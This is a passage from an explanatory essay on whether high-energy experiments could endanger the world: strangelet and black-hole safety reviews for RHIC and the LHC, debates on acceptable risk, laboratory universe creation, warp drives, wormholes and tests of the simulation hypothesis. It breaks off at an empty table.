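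Computing might require much lighter holes. Seth Lloyd calculated in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000) that a one-kilogram computer compressed into a black hole could perform about 10^32 operations in the 10^−19 seconds before it evaporated. A one-kilogram hole is already within the dangerous range when it forms. In *Black holes as tools for quantum computing by advanced extraterrestrial civilizations*, Dvali and Osmanov (2023) go further and argue that every sufficiently advanced civilization will use black holes in its computers because nothing else stores quantum information as efficiently. This claim is speculative, since no such civilization has been observed, and it leaves out the resources needed to make the holes and read out the results. But a superintelligence that wanted as much computation as possible would have a practical reason to make small black holes, even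 if it had no interest in vacuum experiments.

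## What did the safety reviews of real colliders show?

Physicists have written formal reviews of these hazards for two machines: the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory, which began colliding gold nuclei in 2000, and the LHC. The reviewers had little trouble ruling out vacuum decay, because every natural collision in our past light cone counts as evidence against it. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* puts the chance that a gold collision at RHIC would start vacuum decay below 2 × 10^−26. Strangelets and black holes are harder to rule out in this way, because they do visible damage only if they come to rest inside a planet or star, and most of those that cosmic rays might produce would be moving very fast.

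*The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study, traces the RHIC review to remarks that the physicist Frank Wilczek published in *Scientific American* in July 1999. Wilczek dismissed the idea that RHIC might make black holes. He called strangelets a "speculative but quite respectable possibility", but said a strangelet disaster was "not plausible". The media took up the story anyway, and before the end of the month Brookhaven's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to report on the dangers.

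### How a strangelet could destroy the Earth

Kent breaks the fear down into five conditions, all of which would have to hold:

1. Strange matter, made of up, down and strange quarks, is stable.
2. Long-lived strangelets with a negative electric charge can exist.
3. Gold collisions at RHIC can produce them.
4. A strangelet can survive the further collisions that slow it to rest in the surrounding matter.
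5. It then fuses with nuclei and grows until it has consumed the Earth.

Strange matter might be stable because of the exclusion principle. As more quarks of the same kind crowd together, they have to occupy states of higher energy. A third kind of quark makes new low-energy states available, but strange quarks are heavier, so creating them takes energy. In 1984 Edward Witten suggested that the new states might lower the total energy by more than the extra mass raises it, in which case strange matter would be more stable than iron. Ordinary nuclei would still last, because many of their quarks would have to turn into strange quarks at once. Nobody can calculate from first principles which effect is larger. In the rough models physicists use instead, the forces between quarks mostly push strange matter apart, and it holds together only if the models' other constants take unusual values. The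 four reviewers considered stability unlikely but not impossible.

Surface effects also make small strangelets less stable. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) cites an estimate that these effects add 50 MeV (million electronvolts) per nucleon to the energy of a strangelet as heavy as 20 nucleons, and 85 MeV per nucleon to one as heavy as 10. The binding energy of an ordinary nucleus is only about 7 MeV per nucleon.

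A strangelet's charge is probably positive. An up quark has a charge of +2/3, while down and strange quarks have −1/3 each, so equal numbers of all three would cancel out. Strange quarks are heavier, so there should be slightly fewer of them, leaving a positive charge. A positive strangelet would gather electrons like any other nucleus and repel nearby nuclei. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* calculates that a strangelet with a charge of 6 would fuse with hydrogen at room temperature about 10^−200,000 times per second. Stronger forces between quarks could make the charge negative, but they would also make the strangelet less likely to hold together.

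Collisions between heavy nuclei are also a poor way to make strangelets. They reach about 1.6 trillion degrees, while a strangelet would break up at some tens of billions, so physicists compare the task to making an ice cube in a furnace. The four reviewers estimated the yield from the way ordinary nuclei form in collisions. Each additional nucleon makes a clump about 50 times rarer, and each strange quark makes it another five times rarer. A strangelet as heavy as 20 nucleons with a charge of −1 needs 22 strange quarks. Nearly every collision produces a deuteron, a nucleus of two nucleons, so 18 more nucleons have to join it. The yield per collision is then

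0.02^18 × 0.2^22 ≈ 10^−46

RHIC's planned ten-year run was to include 2 × 10^11 collisions, so the chance of producing even one such strangelet was 2 × 10^−35. The reviewers considered this estimate far too high because it assumes every suitable clump turns into strange matter. But the estimate also extrapolates from much smaller clumps, so its exact exponent is unreliable.

If a negative strangelet did form, it could plausibly destroy the Earth. If it moved slower than about a tenth of the speed of light, it might stop in the walls around the detector. It would attract a nucleus, absorb it and become positive, then capture electrons until it was negative again. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, estimate that it would sink to the centre of the Earth once it weighed 0.3 billionths of a gram. Above 1.5 billionths of a gram, it would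 be larger than an atom and its charge would no longer matter. The Earth would end up as a ball of strange matter about 100 metres in radius. Growth might stop earlier, for instance if the strangelet reached a stable form with positive charge, but the theory is too uncertain to rely on that.

No search has found a strangelet. *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (2008) describes two searches, one at CERN and one at Brookhaven's older AGS accelerator, led by Jack Sandweiss, another of the four reviewers. The AGS search showed that collisions there produced fewer than about one strangelet per billion. In 2009 a group that included Sandweiss reported none in 15 grams of lunar soil. Bob Holdom, Jing Ren and Chen Zhang argued in 2018 that the most stable quark matter might contain only up and down quarks, and no strange ones, in lumps of at least about 300 nucleons.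 But in 2022 astronomers estimated the mass of the compact star HESS J1731-347 at only 0.77 times the Sun's and suggested that it might consist of strange matter. Their estimate depends on assumptions about the star's distance and atmosphere, so it does not settle the question.

The physicists Sheldon Glashow and Richard Wilson also described the danger as a chain of conditions. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) quotes their verdicts that strangelets were conceivable, stable lumps unlikely, and production at RHIC "exceedingly unlikely". They wanted evidence from nature as well, because "the word 'unlikely', however many times it is repeated, just isn't enough" to reassure anyone about a total disaster.

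### The evidence from the Moon and from supernovae

The Moon has no atmosphere to block cosmic rays, and both cosmic rays and lunar soil contain iron, so iron nuclei have been colliding there for billions of years. If one of these collisions had made a dangerous strangelet that came to rest, the Moon would now be a small ball of strange matter.

The difficulty is that a cosmic ray strikes a target at rest, so whatever it produces keeps moving fast, and later collisions would probably tear a strangelet apart. The reviewers tried four assumptions about the strangelets' speeds and then adopted a figure slightly worse than the worst result. It makes a strangelet a million times less likely to survive on the Moon than at RHIC. Since the Moon still exists, the number of survivors to be expected there cannot be much above one. The risk from RHIC's ten-year run is therefore at most about

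2 × 10^11 / (number of collisions on the Moon × 10^−6)

The result depends on which lunar collisions one accepts as equivalent to RHIC's.

| Collisions on the Moon | Number in 5 billion years | Upper bound on the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, at AGS energy | 10^28 | 2 × 10^−11 |
| Iron on iron, at RHIC energy | 2 × 10^22 | 10^−5 |
| Gold on iron, at AGS energy | 10^23 | 2 × 10^−6 |
| Gold on iron, at RHIC energy | 2 × 10^17 | 1 |

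For the collisions most like RHIC's, the bound is 1, which rules nothing out. The reviewers preferred the most reassuring figure, 2 × 10^−11, but their reason relied on the theory that the bound was supposed to check. That theory predicts that strangelets form more easily at lower energies and that iron is nearly as good as gold for making them.

All these bounds disappear if strangelets form only at rest relative to the midpoint of the collision. Every strangelet that cosmic rays made on the Moon would then move too fast to survive, while every one made at RHIC would be slow. Dar and colleagues assumed this worst case, and also that only nuclei as heavy as gold or lead could make strangelets, and only at RHIC's energy or above. They considered cosmic rays that collide almost head-on in space, which would leave behind slow strangelets that mix with the interstellar gas and end up in new stars.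 A strangelet that consumed a star like the Sun would release about 10^46 joules and look like a supernova.

Let p be the probability that one collision at RHIC makes a slow strangelet. By their estimate, the gas that forms one star would by now have collected 10^16 p strangelets. In a galaxy of 25 billion stars, over ten billion years, strangelets would destroy

(2.5 × 10^10 × 10^16 p) / 10^10 years = 2.5 × 10^16 p stars per year

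Such a galaxy has at most about five supernovae per thousand years, and astronomers would have noticed an additional 2.5 of a new kind. So 2.5 × 10^16 p is below 2.5 × 10^−3, and p is below 10^−19. This puts the risk from ten years of running RHIC below 2 × 10^−8. If strangelets consume stars too slowly to cause an explosion, the bound on the risk rises to 2 × 10^−6.

This argument also has a gap. A strangelet that lasted longer than a ten-millionth of a second, but far less than the millions of years a star takes to form, could come to rest and start growing at RHIC yet decay harmlessly in space. The Moon argument does not have this gap, because a strangelet there would have as much time to grow as one at RHIC. Both arguments would fail only if strangelets formed solely at rest and had a lifetime in this range. The reviewers called such combinations contrived, but conceded that observation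 alone cannot provide a fully satisfactory bound. Kent discussed the gaps in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000) and noted that they do not affect the theoretical arguments.

### How small a risk is small enough?

The first version of the Brookhaven review gave bounds about ten times weaker, at 2 × 10^−10, 10^−4 and 2 × 10^−5. The reviewers wrote that even the two larger figures left "a comfortable margin of error". Kent objected that with six billion people alive, a risk of 10^−4 means 600,000 expected deaths. The revised bound of 10^−5 still allows 60,000, and the main supernova bound allows 120. Kent doubted that RHIC would have been approved if it had been certain to kill 120 people.

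These numbers are upper bounds on how many people RHIC was likely to kill, not estimates, and the true risk may well be zero. But anyone who relies on the bound alone has to ask whether they would go ahead if the risk were that high.

Kent later suggested how the reviewers might have overestimated the safety margin. If RHIC had been almost certain to destroy the Earth, some 10,000 dangerous strangelets should have come to rest on the Moon, and the Moon's survival would be practically impossible. But if RHIC had a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying the Earth, the expected number would be just one, and the Moon would have had a 37% (e^−1) chance of surviving. Dar and colleagues made a similar mistake when they wrote that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years. Their bound allows one dangerous strangelet over that time, so it is consistent with a high chance of disaster.

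To find a better standard, Kent turned to British rules for radioactive waste, which require operators to keep reducing the yearly risk of serious harm until it is below one in a million. An accident of this kind would typically kill about five people. Treating each expected death alike gives a limit for killing everyone of

10^−6 × 5 / (6 × 10^9) ≈ 10^−15 per year

Kent argued that the risk should be well below this, since most people are less willing to accept one large disaster than the same number of separate deaths. Counting the 10^17 people who might live during the Earth's remaining billion years lowers the limit to 10^−22. The best Moon bound is 2 × 10^−12 per year, 2,000 times even the more lenient limit.

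Alvaro De Rújula, who led a CERN panel on the question, called it "absurd" to multiply such a probability by the world's population. Others at CERN and Brookhaven discussed an "asteroid test", which would accept any risk smaller than the chance of extinction by asteroid, about 10^−9 per year. The best Moon bound passes this test easily. Kent replied that an unavoidable danger does not entitle anyone to impose an avoidable one on others. He accepted that scientific benefits might justify some risk, but not that they could make that risk negligible. The exact limit is debatable, especially where it depends on future lives, but the objection to the word "comfortable" does not depend on the exact limit.

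After Kent's criticism, the reviewers removed the reassuring descriptions of their bounds, declined to say what level of risk would be acceptable, and wrote that "ultimately, we rely on compelling physics arguments". Kent considered this an adequate scientific response. But the US government had relied partly on the first version when it authorized the experiments, and Brookhaven's website still directed readers to that version in April 2003.

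The revised case is still strong. A disaster could happen only if several theoretical arguments were all wrong, and the forces that could give a strangelet a dangerous charge also tend to break it up.

### Black holes that never evaporate

The safety case against strangelets seems weaker for the LHC than for RHIC, because natural collisions between heavy nuclei become much rarer at higher energies. Dar and colleagues calculated that their safety margin would be about 50,000 times smaller for the LHC, which would weaken the ten-year bound to roughly one in a thousand. They recommended finding better evidence or relying more on theory.

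Ellis and colleagues, who wrote the LHC's safety report, had eight years of RHIC data to test the theory. The numbers of different particles the collisions produced matched the furnace picture. Collisions between copper nuclei, which are close to iron in size, fitted it as well as those between gold nuclei, which supports the use of iron on the Moon as a stand-in. Ellis and colleagues predicted that lead collisions at the LHC would be at least as hot as RHIC's and have a lower density of surplus nucleons, making strangelets even less likely. The LHC began colliding lead in 2010, and its measurements have confirmed the predictions about temperature and density.

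The LHC mainly collides protons, and each of its two largest detectors was to record about 10^17 proton collisions over its lifetime. Ellis and colleagues calculate that more than 3 × 10^22 cosmic rays with energies equivalent to the LHC's or higher have struck the Earth since it formed. Across all the stars in the visible universe, natural collisions have repeated the LHC's whole programme about 10^31 times.

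Physicists' reasons for believing that colliders would not make dangerous black holes changed twice between 1999 and 2008. In 1999 the Brookhaven reviewers argued that gravity was far too weak for RHIC to make a black hole. Theorists then took seriously the possibility of extra dimensions, which could make gravity strong enough for the LHC to make one. CERN's 2003 report relied instead on Hawking radiation, which would destroy such a hole almost at once, and the 2008 studies added an argument that works even if Hawking was wrong. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) considers the 1999 statements substantially mistaken and criticizes physicists for replacing each failed argument with another. It also quotes John Ellis, who told *Physics World* in 2010 that the reviews had been a "foregone conclusion". The criticism is a little unfair to the RHIC review, because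 RHIC's nucleons collided at only 0.2 TeV, too little energy to make a black hole even in the newer theories.

Giddings and Mangano (2008) make the most thorough of these arguments in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*. They assume that black holes do not evaporate. Most would start with an electric charge, because they would form from charged quarks. Charged holes made by cosmic rays would stop in the Earth if their mass was below about 7 TeV, and in the Sun even at well over 100 TeV. Both bodies have survived, so charged holes must be harmless.

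A stable black hole could be neutral only if some quantum effect removed its charge while the closely related effect behind Hawking radiation failed, and nobody has a consistent theory in which this happens. A neutral black hole made by a cosmic ray would fly straight through the Earth. A few made at the LHC might be slow enough to stay, because the two beams there have equal and opposite momentum.

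Whether the Earth would then be in danger depends on how far the stronger gravity reaches. Beyond that distance, gravity has its ordinary strength, which is negligible for such a light object. If the distance is less than about 20 nanometres, the hole would need billions of years to grow, longer than the Sun will last. With only one or two extra dimensions, the distance could be larger, and the Earth might last only tens or hundreds of thousands of years.

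For those cases, Giddings and Mangano examined white dwarfs, the dense remains of stars like the Sun. It would take some 3 million kilometres of rock to slow a neutral hole, but only about 1.5 kilometres of white-dwarf matter. Cosmic rays should therefore have left such holes inside white dwarfs, and the holes would have destroyed the stars long before they reached the ages of a billion years or more that astronomers observe. This rules out any crossover distance above about 1.5 nanometres, so no distance is both dangerous to the Earth and compatible with the survival of the white dwarfs. The calculation allows for the possibility that the fastest cosmic rays are all iron nuclei.

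Neutron stars provide a second check. They are dense enough to stop any such hole, but their magnetic fields keep out the most energetic cosmic rays, so the holes would have to form elsewhere, for instance in a companion star, and then fall in.

### The next generation of colliders

CERN's *Future Circular Collider Feasibility Study Report* (2025) includes a safety plan that focuses on protecting staff and neighbours. It mainly covers the first stage, an electron–positron machine with a much lower collision energy than the LHC. CERN does not appear to have published a review of exotic hazards for the proton collider that would follow in the same tunnel.

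Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV collider*, did their own analysis of stable black holes and found that observations of white dwarfs rule out dangerous charged holes at 100 TeV. For neutral holes, the answer depends on the energy at which gravity becomes strong. With two extra dimensions, the most worrying case, white dwarfs rule out neutral holes if this energy is below 7.3 TeV, and the collider could not make any if it were 14 TeV or more. Between those values, neither argument rules out such holes, but by their formulas, one would need more than two million years to consume the Earth.

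They suggested that very energetic neutrinos from space could close the gap, because magnetic fields do not keep neutrinos away from neutron stars. The record neutrino that KM3NeT detected in 2023 was not energetic enough. On their cautious assumptions, a neutrino would need more than ten times that energy to make a black hole in the gap.

The evidence from dense stars has a gap at 100 TeV and runs out above 770 TeV, because it depends on single cosmic rays striking matter at rest, and those collisions aren't known to reach higher energies. Head-on collisions between cosmic rays reach much higher energies but don't help with neutral black holes, which, as Giddings and Mangano point out, would fly out of the galaxy. For a ring around the Moon with a collision energy of 14,000 TeV, natural collisions provide good evidence about vacuum decay and almost none about stable neutral black holes.

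Strangelets become less likely as collisions get hotter, so a larger collider of the usual kind should be safer in this respect. But a civilization that wanted strange matter would not use hot collisions to make it. It might try to assemble cold particles that already contain strange quarks, and neither the Moon's survival nor the theory of hot collisions shows whether that would be safe.

Kent's standard would be even stricter for vacuum decay, because the acceptable risk falls as the number of people at risk grows. For a civilization of 10^20 people, the radiation rule would allow a risk of at most 5 × 10^−26 per year. For collisions at 10^10 GeV, the record of natural collisions shows only that the risk from each new one is below about 10^−10. Even with one collision a year, that bound would be about 10^15 times too high, so the builders would need a theoretical argument to show that the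 risk is low enough.

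## Could creating a universe or bending spacetime be dangerous?

To create a universe, an experimenter would have to raise a tiny region of space to a vacuum with far more energy than ours, the reverse of vacuum decay. Cosmologists widely believe our own universe was in such a state in its first moments and expanded exponentially, which they call inflation. In most calculations, a laboratory universe would also inflate, but into its own space rather than ours.

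### How a few kilograms could become a universe

Guth, in *Can A Man-Made Universe Be Achieved by Quantum Tunneling*, explains inflation with a piston. Suppose a chamber contains high-energy vacuum and someone pulls the piston out. A gas would thin out, but the energy density of a vacuum stays the same, so the enlarged chamber contains more energy. Whoever pulled the piston must have supplied it by working against an inward pull. The vacuum therefore has negative pressure, p = −ρc^2, where ρ is its mass density. In general relativity, the strength of gravity depends on

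ρ + 3p/c^2 = ρ − 3ρ = −2ρ

The minus sign makes gravity repulsive, and the region grows exponentially at the rate χ = sqrt(8πGρ/3). It has to be large enough to begin with, about c/χ in radius. If its wall is light, this corresponds to a critical mass of

M_c = (4π/3) ρ (c/χ)^3 = c^3/(2Gχ)

Grand unified theories, which would combine the electromagnetic, weak and strong forces, suggest a vacuum with an energy scale of perhaps 10^14 GeV. At that scale, the critical radius is 8 × 10^−26 metres and the critical mass is about 60 kilograms, which Guth rounds to 10 kilograms. The region would be roughly 10^60 times as dense as an atomic nucleus.

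An outside observer would expect this region to shrink, since its negative pressure pulls the wall inward. Steven Blau, Eduardo Guendelman and Alan Guth explained in 1987 how it can grow anyway. The region expands on the far side of a wormhole, creating new space as it grows. From our side, the wormhole looks like a small black hole. According to Guth's *A Universe in Your Backyard* (1996), it pinches off after about 10^−35 seconds and the new universe does not displace ours. *Cosmological Consequences of Domain Walls Biased by Quantum Gravity* (2025) describes the same inside and outside views for regions that might have formed naturally in the early universe, where people inside would see neither a black hole nor a singularity.

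### Why it is so hard to start

Farhi and Guth (1987), in *An Obstacle to Creating a Universe in the Laboratory*, showed that a spherical bubble that grows past the critical size must have come from an initial singularity, a point where density is infinite and known physics fails. Nobody knows how to make such a singularity. Their proof uses Roger Penrose's theorem that matter collapsing fast enough must end in a singularity. The same reasoning, run backwards in time, shows that space expanding fast enough must have begun in one. The proof assumes that energy density plus pressure is never negative, which is true of almost all matter in classical physics. It covers only spherical bubbles, so a bubble of another shape might avoid the singularity, though Guth doubts it.

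Farhi, Guth and Guven (1990) explored whether quantum mechanics could remove the need for a singularity in *Is it possible to create a universe in the laboratory*. A bubble below the critical mass needs no singularity, but it reaches a maximum size and collapses. They proposed that it might instead tunnel to a larger size with the same mass and then inflate. In units where ħ and c equal one, the exponent in the tunnelling probability is roughly 1/(Gχ^2). At an energy scale of 10^14 GeV, the exponent is 3 × 10^19 and the probability is about 10^(−10^19), which Guth treats as zero for any laboratory.

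The exponent is inversely proportional to the fourth power of the energy scale and reaches one near 7 × 10^18 GeV, a little over half the Planck energy. At that scale, a critical bubble would weigh ten micrograms and contain as much energy as half a tank of petrol. If anyone could concentrate the energy that tightly, the attempt would probably succeed.

Physicists disagree about whether this tunnelling can happen at all. Farhi, Guth and Guven had to generalize the usual method because it broke down. Willy Fischler, Daniel Morgan and Joseph Polchinski got the same answer by another method, but Vachaspati (2007), in *On Constructing Baby Universes and Black Holes*, argues that nobody can show that such universes form, even with quantum effects. *Eternal Inflation, past and future* (2007) notes that, oddly, if the bubble's mass goes to zero, a universe appears without the original space playing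 any part in its creation. *The Lorentzian Geometry of Tunneling in Global de Sitter at Late Time* (2026) studies jumps to a higher vacuum in a universe whose expansion is driven by vacuum energy, and finds that the bubble first appears at the cosmic horizon, which for us would be billions of light years from any laboratory. These jumps are spontaneous, so the result neither rules out an artificial one nor helps an experimenter make one.

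Linde (1992), in *Hard Art of the Universe Creation*, raises a more practical objection. The only known way to produce the starting bubble is to heat something, and in realistic models the hot gas would contain much more energy than the vacuum it was supposed to create. Linde instead estimated the chance that random fluctuations in hot matter would build a large enough region directly. For a field with self-coupling λ, the best possible probability is about

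P = exp(−Cπ^2 / λ^(3/4))

where C is a number near one. With λ = 1, this gives about one in 20,000. With λ = 10^−12, the value that simple models of inflation need to match the observed universe, it gives 10 to the power of minus four billion. The favourable case requires temperatures near the Planck scale, though only a few Planck masses of material, or some tens of micrograms. Linde also warns that the region might start to inflate too early and push away the fluctuations that were still building it up, in which case these figures are upper limits.

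A small bubble also collapses at once, so it has hardly any time to tunnel. Sakai, Nakao and colleagues (2006), in *The universe out of a monopole in the laboratory?*, propose starting instead with a magnetic monopole, a hypothetical stable particle with a single magnetic pole and a core of high-energy vacuum. In their example, adding about 10% to a stable monopole's mass makes it inflate. This still involves a singularity, but it lies in the experimenter's future, so nobody has to make it beforehand. However, the new universe forms beyond the inner horizon of a charged black hole, and small disturbances may make that region unstable. A slightly lighter monopole could inflate by tunneling, but the probability is reasonable only if the energy density of its core is close to the Planck scale.

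Nobody has found a monopole. *From Black Holes to Baby Universes* (Ansoldi, Merali and Guendelman, 2018) cites a claim that accelerators planned for the coming decades might reach the required energies if string theory effects make gravity much stronger at short distances. That is a big assumption, and without it the experiment needs roughly the Planck energy, which is probably out of reach within one solar system.

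### Could the parent universe suffer?

The black hole left behind would be a local danger. A black hole's lifetime grows with the cube of its mass, and according to Scientific American's *Quantum Black Holes*, a hole of a million kilograms explodes within a second. A 10-kilogram remnant would last no more than about 10^−15 seconds and release 9 × 10^17 joules, roughly four times the energy of the Tsar Bomba. The builders would have had to supply all that energy, and they could do the experiment in empty space. A remnant near the Planck scale would release no more energy than burning half a tank of petrol. If small black holes could trigger vacuum decay, a 10-kilogram remnant would pass through the dangerous range of masses as it evaporated.

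The equipment may be the greater danger. The starting region for a universe at 10^14 GeV is about the same size as a critical bubble of lower Higgs vacuum, but needs about 10^15 times as much energy. Builders who could set up a smooth, strong field in a space that small could probably also start vacuum decay, if our vacuum is metastable, and might do so while still learning.

The new bubble itself could threaten us only if it grew into our space. Guendelman and Sakai (2008), in *The universe out of a breathing bubble*, found a model in which it does. The energy per unit area of their bubble's wall has two parts with opposite signs:

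σ = μ + m/(4πR^2)

One part of the wall's energy density, μ, stays constant as the wall stretches, while the other, set by m, thins out like dust as the radius R grows. Such a bubble can swell and shrink repeatedly, but if it loses enough mass, it expands forever. If μ is positive and m is negative, it becomes a separate universe behind a black hole's horizon. If μ is negative and m is positive, no horizon forms and the bubble consumes the universe around it.

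Guendelman and Sakai suggest that a negative μ could come from a field trapped in the wall whose lowest energy is below zero, and they see nothing inconsistent in that. But the bubble also has to lose mass, and for this case they propose a spherical kind of gravitational radiation that does not exist in general relativity and requires a slightly different theory of gravity. No experiment has found such a field or such radiation. In the model, whether the bubble pinches off depends on what the wall is made of, so a careful civilization would want to know that before trying to make one.

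### Would it be wrong to create one?

The creators could neither help the inhabitants nor learn what became of them. Linde notes that they could not leave a written message, because inflation would stretch the writing until the inhabitants lived inside a corner of one letter. The only way to leave a message might be to choose the new universe's physical laws and encode it in them.

Reducing Suffering's *Lab universes creating infinite suffering* argues against creating universes. In many models inflation never stops everywhere, so one laboratory universe would produce infinitely many others. Anything with a nonzero chance of happening would happen in them infinitely often, including every atrocity in human history. Someone who thinks preventing misery matters more than creating happiness would have to oppose creating one. The essay adds that people who have lived fairly pleasant lives may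 underestimate how bad extreme pain is. It also reports an informal online poll of about 100 people, in which 62 opposed creating universes and 37 were in favour.

New universes would also contain happiness and beauty. Guendelman compares their creators to parents, who know that a child will experience pain as well as joy. The comparison is weak, because parents can look after a child, while creators could do nothing for a universe once the neck had closed. Carl Shulman objects instead that if infinitely many universes already exist, there is infinite suffering and happiness whatever anyone does, and a new universe changes at most their relative weight, for which physicists have no agreed measure. Reducing Suffering accepts that this might be right but appeals to the intuition that additional victims matter even in an infinite world.

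There is little reason to hurry to create universes. If Shulman is right, the same reasoning removes most of the case for creating them, and if he is wrong, the stakes could be unlimited and nobody could correct a mistake.

### Warp drives

In 1994 Miguel Alcubierre described a bubble of spacetime that could carry a ship faster than light by contracting space ahead of it and expanding space behind. The bubble requires negative energy density. Quantum theory allows this in small amounts, for instance between two metal plates placed very close together, but limits called quantum inequalities restrict how much can exist and for how long. Nobody has shown how to build a faster-than-light drive within those limits.

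Finazzi, Liberati and Barceló (2009), in *Semiclassical instability of dynamical warp drives*, calculated that quantum effects would destabilize a warp bubble after it formed. The bubble's walls act like black-hole horizons, so passengers would be exposed to Hawking radiation, which would be extremely intense if the negative energy obeyed the quantum inequalities. Their calculation has only one dimension of space, but *Warp Drive Aerodynamics* (2022) finds that with more dimensions, the runaway growth in energy affects only single points at the bubble's ends. *Vacuum polarisation and regular gravitational collapse* (2023) argues that a suitable shape and a slightly zigzag course could keep this growth under control.

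A working warp drive would endanger anyone living at the destination. McMonigal and colleagues (2012), in *The Alcubierre Warp Drive*, traced the paths of particles that a faster-than-light bubble meets. The bubble captures some of the particles moving in its direction, and they gain enormous energy before it releases them on arrival. People at the destination would be "gamma ray and high energy particle blasted into oblivion". Aiming the ship to one side of an inhabited planet might avoid this, but a ship aimed at the planet would be a weapon. According to *Exploring Particle Geodesics in a Warp Drive Spacetime* (2026), the bubble gives its passengers some protection from dust and debris, but not enough for safe travel.

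### Wormholes and time machines

A wormhole that people could travel through also needs negative energy, because one made of ordinary matter collapses before anything can cross it. In simple designs, a throat one metre in radius needs an amount comparable to the mass of Saturn. *Binary Ellis-Bronnikov wormholes in 3+1 numerical relativity* (2026) simulates wormholes supported by an exotic field and finds that a slightly disturbed throat either collapses into a black hole or inflates. A black hole with the mass of Saturn would be a disaster for any planet nearby. An inflating throat is harder to assess because it grows exponentially at first, without forming a horizon that would cut it off from its surroundings, but also sheds the field that supports it.

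A stable wormhole could become a time machine. Guth describes how a traveller would keep one mouth moving in a circle at nearly the speed of light, so that less time passes there than at the other mouth. Someone could later step through and emerge in the past, though never before the wormhole was built.

Stephen Hawking conjectured in 1992 that the laws of physics prevent time machines, an idea known as chronology protection. Just before a wormhole becomes a time machine, quantum fluctuations can pass through it and return almost to the moment they left. They add to themselves on each circuit, and the growing energy should destroy the wormhole before the time machine works. Gott and Li (1998), in *Can the Universe create itself?*, found a model universe with time loops in which this build-up does not occur, so the conjecture remains unproven. If Hawking was right, an attempt to build a time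 machine would destroy the apparatus and, with a planet's mass of exotic matter involved, probably much of the surrounding star system.

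## Could an experiment reveal or end a simulated world?

If our world is a computer simulation, an experiment could end it without producing anything destructive. It might reveal the simulation to the people inside, or require so much computation that whoever runs the program stops it. Both fears assume that somebody is running a program, which nobody has shown. The main reason to take the possibility seriously is an argument the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2003.

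### Three alternatives

An advanced civilization might be able to simulate its own history in enough detail for the simulated people to be conscious. Bostrom (2025), in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, maintains that at least one of three things is then true:

1. Civilizations like ours almost always die out before they can run such "ancestor simulations".
2. Hardly any civilization that can run them does so in significant numbers.
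3. We are almost certainly living in one.

Let f_p be the fraction of civilizations that survive long enough, f_i the fraction of those that are interested, and N the average number of simulations that each interested civilization runs. If every simulated history contains about as many people as a real one, the fraction of all people who live in simulations is

f_sim = f_p f_i N / (f_p f_i N + 1)

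Suppose one civilization in a thousand survives, one survivor in a thousand is interested in running simulations, and each of those runs a billion. Then f_p f_i N is 1,000, and 99.9% of people live in simulations. N could be enormous. *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science* (Greene, 2020) cites a conservative estimate that one computer could simulate all of human history a million times per second. So f_sim is close to one unless f_p or f_i is almost zero.

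The argument assumes that a computer can support a conscious mind, and that people who can't tell which group they belong to should estimate their odds from the size of each group. It does not show which alternative is true. Bostrom gives the third a "substantial probability" but sees no strong evidence for or against any of them.

### Looking for shortcuts

*Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (2019) estimates that simulating every atom in the observable universe would take more than 10^80 operations per second, while simulating a single human mind might take only 10^15 to 10^20. Simulators could run far more worlds with the same computing power if they simplified each one, so if we live in a simulation, it is probably a simplified one. Bostrom expects it to leave out whatever is too small or distant to notice, and to fill in details only when someone looks. A close enough look might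 expose a shortcut or force the computer to do work it would otherwise skip.

Beane, Davoudi and Savage (2012), in *Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation*, started from a method that physicists already use. To calculate how the strong force binds quarks, they replace continuous space with a cubic grid of points, in a simulated region a few times as wide as a proton. Suppose our universe runs on such a grid, with points a distance b apart. A particle's quantum wavelength gets shorter as its energy rises, and a grid can't carry waves much shorter than its spacing. The highest possible energy is therefore roughly

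E_max ≈ ħc/b

Cosmic rays reach about 10^11 GeV, so the spacing can be no more than about 10^−27 metres. If the fastest cosmic rays are heavy nuclei rather than protons, this limit is probably looser by a factor of up to about 50.

A grid close to this limit would also make the most energetic cosmic rays arrive unevenly from different parts of the sky, in a pattern with the symmetry of a cube. This is because the relation between a particle's energy and momentum on a cubic grid would differ between the directions of the cube's edges and its diagonals. If the grid were much finer, protons would lose energy to the microwave background before they could show the pattern. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of possible signs of advanced technology, still lists the pattern as something to look for, and nobody has reported finding it.

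The lack of a pattern is weak evidence against a simulation. Beane and colleagues admit that only very early simulations would be likely to lack the corrections physicists already use to reduce grid effects. Bostrom doubts that simulators would use a uniform grid at all. With a spacing of 10^−27 metres, the Earth alone would need about 10^102 points.

In *On testing the simulation theory* (2017), Campbell, Owhadi and colleagues assume that a simulation works like a video game, which draws only what a player can see. They propose variations on the double-slit experiment, in which particles pass one at a time through two slits and build up a striped pattern on a screen, as waves would. The stripes disappear if a detector registers which slit each particle used. The simplest proposal is to leave the detectors on and unplug the recorder. In another, a computer stores the slit data and the screen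 data on separate USB drives, and the experimenters destroy half of the slit drives at random before anyone looks at the screen data. Campbell and colleagues would take it as evidence for a simulation if stripes appeared whenever nobody could find out which slit the particles had used.

Standard quantum mechanics predicts no stripes in either case, because the detector has already interacted with the particle. A 2004 experiment supports this prediction: Lucia Hackermüller and colleagues in Vienna heated carbon molecules until they gave off light on their way through an interferometer. The light could have revealed the molecules' paths, and the stripes faded even though nobody collected it. The 2017 paper proposes its tests but reports no results. Even if stripes did appear, they might show only that conscious observers have a special role in physics, as Eugene Wigner once believed.

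### Two arguments that we cannot be in a simulation

Vazza (2025), in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, argues that simulating our world would take far too much energy, which would mean there is no simulation to shut down. Erasing one bit of information at temperature T requires at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Vazza multiplies this by the maximum number of bits that a region of a given size and energy can hold, assuming the computer is as cold as the microwave background.

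| What the computer simulates | Information in bits | Energy needed to store it |
|---|---|---|
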